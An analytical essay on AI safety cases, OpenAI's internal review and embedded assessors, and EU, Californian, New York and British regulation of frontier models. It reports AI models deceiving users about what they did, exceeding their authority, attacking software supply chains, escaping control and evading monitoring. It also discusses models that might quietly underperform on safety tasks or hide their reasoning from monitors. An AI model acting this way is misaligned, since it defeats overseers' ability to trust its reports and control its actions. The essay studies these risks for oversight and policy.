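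Control Room can confirm that someone approved a safety case, but not that its argument is sound. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration only six weeks before it announced that research jobs must have one, so an "approved safety case" in November may fall well short of what the September guidelines described. The November account also says that OpenAI "may" take its decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear which decisions the group has to see.

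OpenAI's proposal for the whole industry is less developed. Its leaders suggested that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a defined capability threshold, but left open how to enforce this (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). They would base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. The company's published figures use its own internal code as the text, so outsiders can't reproduce them, which leaves an auditor little to check.

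### GPT-6.1 Astra as a recorded refusal

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. This decision was about release, so the training guidelines did not govern it, but it shows that OpenAI was willing to reject a model.

Two findings led OpenAI to shelve the model's release. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing without permission and sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. It had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026) that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She said the bar is extremely high for models that OpenAI ships to users.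 It may therefore be lower for models that employees use.

An outsider can check when OpenAI announced the refusal, which official explained it and which faults she named. But Jain described the faults in words, and her description does not show how far the model fell short, whether OpenAI set the pass mark before seeing the results, or whether anyone disagreed.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, offers a limited comparison. In simulations before its release, Britain's AI Security Institute found that it attacked the software supply chain in 29.2% of attempts, for example by trying to slip malicious code into shared programs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% (Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation.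 Still, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and refused its successor. Perhaps the successor fell just below a fixed standard, or perhaps OpenAI mainly requires a new model to be no worse than the last, which would be a weak rule if the last model was already unsafe.

Cancelling a planned product is some evidence that OpenAI's review is more than a formality. But the model's faults would also have annoyed customers, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as normal business and said the model would not have been good for users. Refusing a model that customers would have loved would be much stronger evidence. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

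### Apollo Research's four claims

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. One is Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI deception. Its team of six will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess. They can be read as a small safety argument about subversion, meaning covert action of this kind:

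| Claim | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | The model had a reason to learn subversion. It may not have done so, but the other evidence would have to be stronger |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | The model will subvert in some conditions. OpenAI would have to show that these do not arise in use, or that its safeguards would cope |
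| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Subversion has already happened, so OpenAI would have to stop relying on the models' good behaviour and investigate |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Clean tests and clean records of internal use would count for much less |

Detectability matters most because the strength of the evidence for two of the other claims depends on it. Suppose a subversive model has a 90% chance of being caught during months of internal use. A clean record then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the model being loyal, which raises belief in its loyalty from 50% to 91%. If the model can conceal its reasoning and the chance of catching it is only 20%, the ratio is 1.25 and belief rises only to 56%. The model's actions might still give it away, but OpenAI would need a separate argument that its monitors could recognise subversion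 from actions alone.

If Apollo instead found an attempt at subversion, that would be slight evidence that such attempts can be detected, but it would not show how many had gone unnoticed.

Earlier work gives reasons to doubt two of the claims. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the training method that OpenAI and Apollo used to reduce scheming, and acknowledges that the models' improved ability to recognise tests may have distorted the results. The results also depended on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning. The September guidelines try to protect that reasoning by hiding it from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach models to disguise it. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so the first industry threshold it proposes would focus on monitoring.

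Even if all four claims are true, they describe only the models and training that Apollo examined. OpenAI would need to argue separately that the claims will also hold for the next run.

### What the assessors can see and publish

The other three assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can see safety case documentation but cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

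The terms also restrict whom the assessors can talk to. OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help assessors find their blind spots. An assessor who cannot speak freely to staff may never learn which files to request. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases also approve the members of the assessment teams.

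OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

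These terms improve on those of a pilot that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research carried out in July and August. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* appeared in October.

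The strongest objections come from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. In September Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access", of the kind Anthropic later gave METR. The researchers said the November terms broke this promise and made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why these conversations were necessary. The researchers' dismissal, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, may have given them a grievance, but it could also make current employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

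David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over what he saw as a broken culture. He argued that the company was moving from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, and wanted the redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear power plant (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The new procedure's three vetoes and written dissent will achieve little if everyone has only a few days to read the safety case and must meet a launch date.

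OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and can request a formal statement about anything they learn informally. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is considerably more than an outside researcher normally gets. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four firms is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce may partly fill this gap in 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform release decisions. For now, the assessors could learn a lot about the models without finding out whether someone wrote a serious dissent or whether an approver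 read it.

### When models help to produce the evidence

OpenAI uses models throughout this process to look for flaws in training tasks, investigate alerts, monitor other models and try to break out of test environments. Outside assessors also use models. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

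People can correct for an assistant's honest mistakes by measuring how often it makes them, but correcting is hard if the assistant does worse work on particular subjects and hides it. OpenAI has reason to consider this possibility because GPT-6.1 Astra did not always accurately report what it had done.

A model might, for example, have ethical doubts about tasks that look harmful out of context, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. Doing such a task poorly without saying so would damage a safety case much more than openly refusing, because the poor attempt would look like a completed check and people would not know there was a gap to fill.

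Suppose OpenAI uses such a model to look for holes in a test environment, and the model's ordinary coding work suggests that each attempt has a 20% chance of finding a serious hole if one exists. Ten independent attempts would all miss the hole about 11% of the time. If the chance is really 10%, they would all miss it about 35% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of a secure environment after ten attempts that find nothing would then be about 2.9 rather than 9.3, so an approver who relied on the model's ordinary coding performance would overestimate the evidence by a factor of about three. The overestimate could be larger, because a model that deliberately avoids a task may do so in every attempt.

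A clean log from a monitor that looks for forbidden actions would not rule out that a model is holding back. If researchers use a model from one run to gather evidence for approving the next, a fault in the first run could weaken the check on the second.

To check a model's work, researchers could hide known flaws in the material and count how many the model finds. If it finds 18 of 20, its report that there are no others deserves some trust, provided it didn't recognise the planted ones as a test. Researchers could also have people redo a random sample of the work, or give the same task to a model from another developer. The safety case should state which parts of the evidence a model produced and how they were checked, so the person writing the dissent knows where to start.

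## What current law asks developers to show

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety policies and can rewrite them. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have added legal duties for developers of the most capable models. The European rules call for a reasoned explanation and the two American laws mostly call for disclosure, but none of them requires a developer to prove that a model is safe.

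| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What the developer must show | Why it considers the model's risks acceptable | How it manages catastrophic risk, with a summary of its findings | Much the same as in California |
| Standard | "Acceptable", by criteria that the developer sets and justifies | No set level of safety, but its statements must not mislead | Mainly disclosure |
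| Who loses if the evidence is thin | The developer, who should not proceed. To impose a fine, the Commission must find a breach | The state, which must prove a violation | The state |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | The attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general |
| What record survives | A full report at the AI Office, and documentation for ten years | Published documents, and the unredacted originals for five years | Published documents and incident reports |

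### The EU: a reasoned explanation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The European Commission describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Developers who don't sign it still have to obey the Act.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety procedure. A developer first lists the risks its model could pose. The list must include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with criteria in its own safety framework. For these four risks, the criteria must include measurable levels,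 at least one of which the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, for example to allow for weak testing, and judge the risks both individually and together.

Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its risks are acceptable, but "acceptable" has no fixed meaning. A developer may give its estimate in words, such as "probability: unlikely", and Anthropic's staff survey showed how much a loose category can hide. Two developers could tolerate very different risks and both comply, as long as the AI Office accepts their reasons.

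The developer gives those reasons in a Model Report, which must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. An auditor would want all of this, but the report need not include internal dissents or name the person who made the decision, so a developer could comply and still leave an auditor unsure whom to question.

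The requirement that may help an auditor most is a minor one, that the report include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test. With the fifty attacks from a disconnected machine, any one of the five would probably show the model failing to reach the network. Like a nuclear inspector's few samples, five could easily miss an occasional fault, but the AI Office can ask for more.

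The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and already has an interim version. The developer does not need the office's approval to release the model, whereas a nuclear operator needs permission before starting a reactor. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

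The rules for reopening a decision are stronger. A developer must update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or near miss. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. It must normally send an update on its most capable models every six months.

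### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate the model unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The second exception saves work when a new model is hardly different from the last, but it depends on the earlier model being a sound basis for comparison. The Code lets a developer use a model that went on sale before the safety chapter existed, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is uncomfortably close to the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Small changes could also add up, because the Code allows minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. If a developer compared each release with the one before and allowed a 2% increase each time,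 the tenth would be about 22% more capable than the original.

Under the Code's strict definition of independence, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. After release, the developer must also give outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 working days. These terms are better in some ways than those OpenAI gave its embedded assessors. However, the evaluators' task is to test the model, and they do not have to judge whether the developer's argument follows from the tests. METR did make that judgement when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

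That leaves the AI Office as the main official critic of the argument. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require developers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When overseeing signatories of the Code, the European Commission concentrates on whether they follow it. A developer that follows every step but reaches a poor judgement may therefore be harder to penalise than one that skips a step.

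### California and New York: disclosure

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, replaced that approach with one that a State Assembly analysis calls "very light-touch".

The main duty in California's SB-53, as stated in the bill's official digest (reproduced by CalMatters), is for a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches safety. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the developer must also post a report before releasing a new model, send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

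The word "implement" means that a developer cannot publish a framework and then ignore it. But the developer chooses what goes into the framework, so a developer that promises little and keeps its promise has complied. The company that ran fifty attacks from a disconnected machine could report in good faith that it had found no dangerous ability, and it would not have to show the logs to anyone outside the company.

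As enacted, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This comes closest to a standard for the developer's judgement. A court could ask whether a company had reasonable grounds for saying its model was safe, although the state would have to bring the case and prove it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

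California requires more than the EU in one respect, because developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The European Code's duty not to proceed also covers development and internal use, but its deadline for a Model Report depends on the model going on the market. A company could therefore avoid reporting on an experimental model that it never sells, even though the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental.

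Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). According to Davis Polk, developers will have "to publish transparency reports about their models" and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report an incident. Lawmakers dropped the third-party audits that earlier drafts had required (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

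New York's law differs from California's mainly in that a new office in the department can make rules, and large developers will pay for its work. The office may be able to specify what a useful report contains without another law. For now, New York requires disclosure but not a justified conclusion about safety.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study that Scott Singer led at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the law a year after it passed. The study describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The aim is to learn enough about AI risks to write better laws later.

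During that year, some hypothetical risks became documented incidents, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. New York and Illinois also adopted similar legal frameworks. But several basic choices were still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

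The study's recommendations suggest that checking has lagged behind disclosure. Singer and his colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to do more. They recommend that it build up the organisations that can assess models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The wording of the law may explain part of the problem with incidents. As enacted, it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody may fit neither category. The European Code covers such a break-in more clearly, because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity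 breach involving their model within five days.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, rather than SB 53.

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company failed to follow its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. He had to subpoena this information, which suggests that the reports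 required by SB 53 had not given him a full picture.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If other developers have the same problem, that may help show that OpenAI was not unusually careless, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its oversight.

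The suit could show how far a court will examine a developer's judgement. If OpenAI said that it monitored every test, a court could check this against its logs. A claim that its safeguards are sufficient is harder to judge, because a company may sincerely believe it on weak evidence. A court could ask what evidence OpenAI had at the time, much as it might ask whether a nuclear inspector acted reasonably.

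The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A judge would have to weigh the risk itself, a task SB 53 leaves to the developer. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes reported them, and a settlement could leave the question open.

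The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, and $5 billion if each of a million users who relied on a misleading statement did.

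If the state wins, companies may publish vaguer frameworks for fear that their words will be used against them. Their lawyers may also discourage staff from writing the frank dissents that OpenAI's guidelines call for, because the state could use them in court. Regulators could reduce the first problem by specifying how detailed a framework must be. Courts could reduce the second by treating a dissent that the company answered with evidence as a sign of care, and by giving a company no credit for a file that contains no dissents.

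Four non-profit organisations have separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at several developers, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. This case may reveal more than Bonta's about whether courts will question practices common throughout the industry.

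### Britain's proposal for independent proof

A lawsuit usually comes after the harm. In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed checks that would come earlier. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the report.

Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that companies used different safety thresholds and judged their own compliance. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models only if their developers cooperate. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained in September that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block them (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

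*Guardrails for Growth* proposes that ministers decide what risks society should accept, the institute supply technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the limits. Developers of high-risk systems would have to "substantiate" their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. A material change to a system, its safeguards or its use would lead to a new assessment.

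This would come much closer to a nuclear safety case than the three existing regimes do. The developer would carry the burden of proof before release, and ministers would set the level of acceptable risk. Ministers should also set the required level of confidence, because otherwise a developer could nominally meet the limit with a weak argument that the risk is very low.

### Cost, delay, competence and capture

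For the largest developers, cost is a poor reason to reject a review. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months, which would cost about $120,000 even at $30,000 per person-month. Reviewing every version in every setting would cost far more and would burden smaller companies. The European Code therefore allows smaller companies to write less detailed reports, and lets any developer reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

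Delay is a more serious objection. The DeepMind review lasted three months, and developers replace their models every few months, so a review that began only once a model was finished could take up much of that model's commercial life. The wait might also keep an older, less safe model in use. Reviewers could avoid most of the delay by starting during training and then checking only what has changed. A regulator could also fast-track updates that only strengthen safeguards.

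Finding competent reviewers may be the hardest part. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, discuss the human rights committee's similar plan for a single AI regulator and warn that one body may not understand industries as different as healthcare and law. This is a good reason for a regulator to borrow specialists, but a weaker objection to central review of a model's general abilities, such as breaking into computers, because these do not depend on the customer's industry.

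*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 98% of experts thought third-party audits before release were technically feasible. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that such audits would effectively reduce it. They gave these opinions in 2024, before models became so good at recognising tests. There may also be too few evaluators to carry out audits that are technically feasible. The European exemption for developers who cannot find an evaluator removes the outside check but leaves the risk unchanged. It would be safer to make the developer wait, or restrict who can use the model, until an evaluator is available.

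The shortage of experts also makes regulatory capture more likely, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. By the time the Carnegie study appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer had joined the California office that receives the risk assessments. Such moves spread knowledge, but reviewers may end up judging a former or future employer. Regulators could require reviewers to disclose these ties and to wait before moving between a developer and a body that reviews it.

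Industry can also exert influence through the standards. The European Code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so a weakness they all share could become the norm. The Code reduces this danger by often requiring the "state of the art", which goes beyond best practice. OpenAI says it wants to help develop industry-wide safety standards. A standards body run by developers could write useful test methods, because they know the models best, but it should not also decide how much risk the public must accept or whether its own members have met the standard.

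Governments have commercial interests too. The British committee hopes AI could add up to £400 billion to the economy after ten years, and that AI assurance will become an export industry. California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The state sued OpenAI anyway, so depending on an industry's money does not always stop a government from challenging it.
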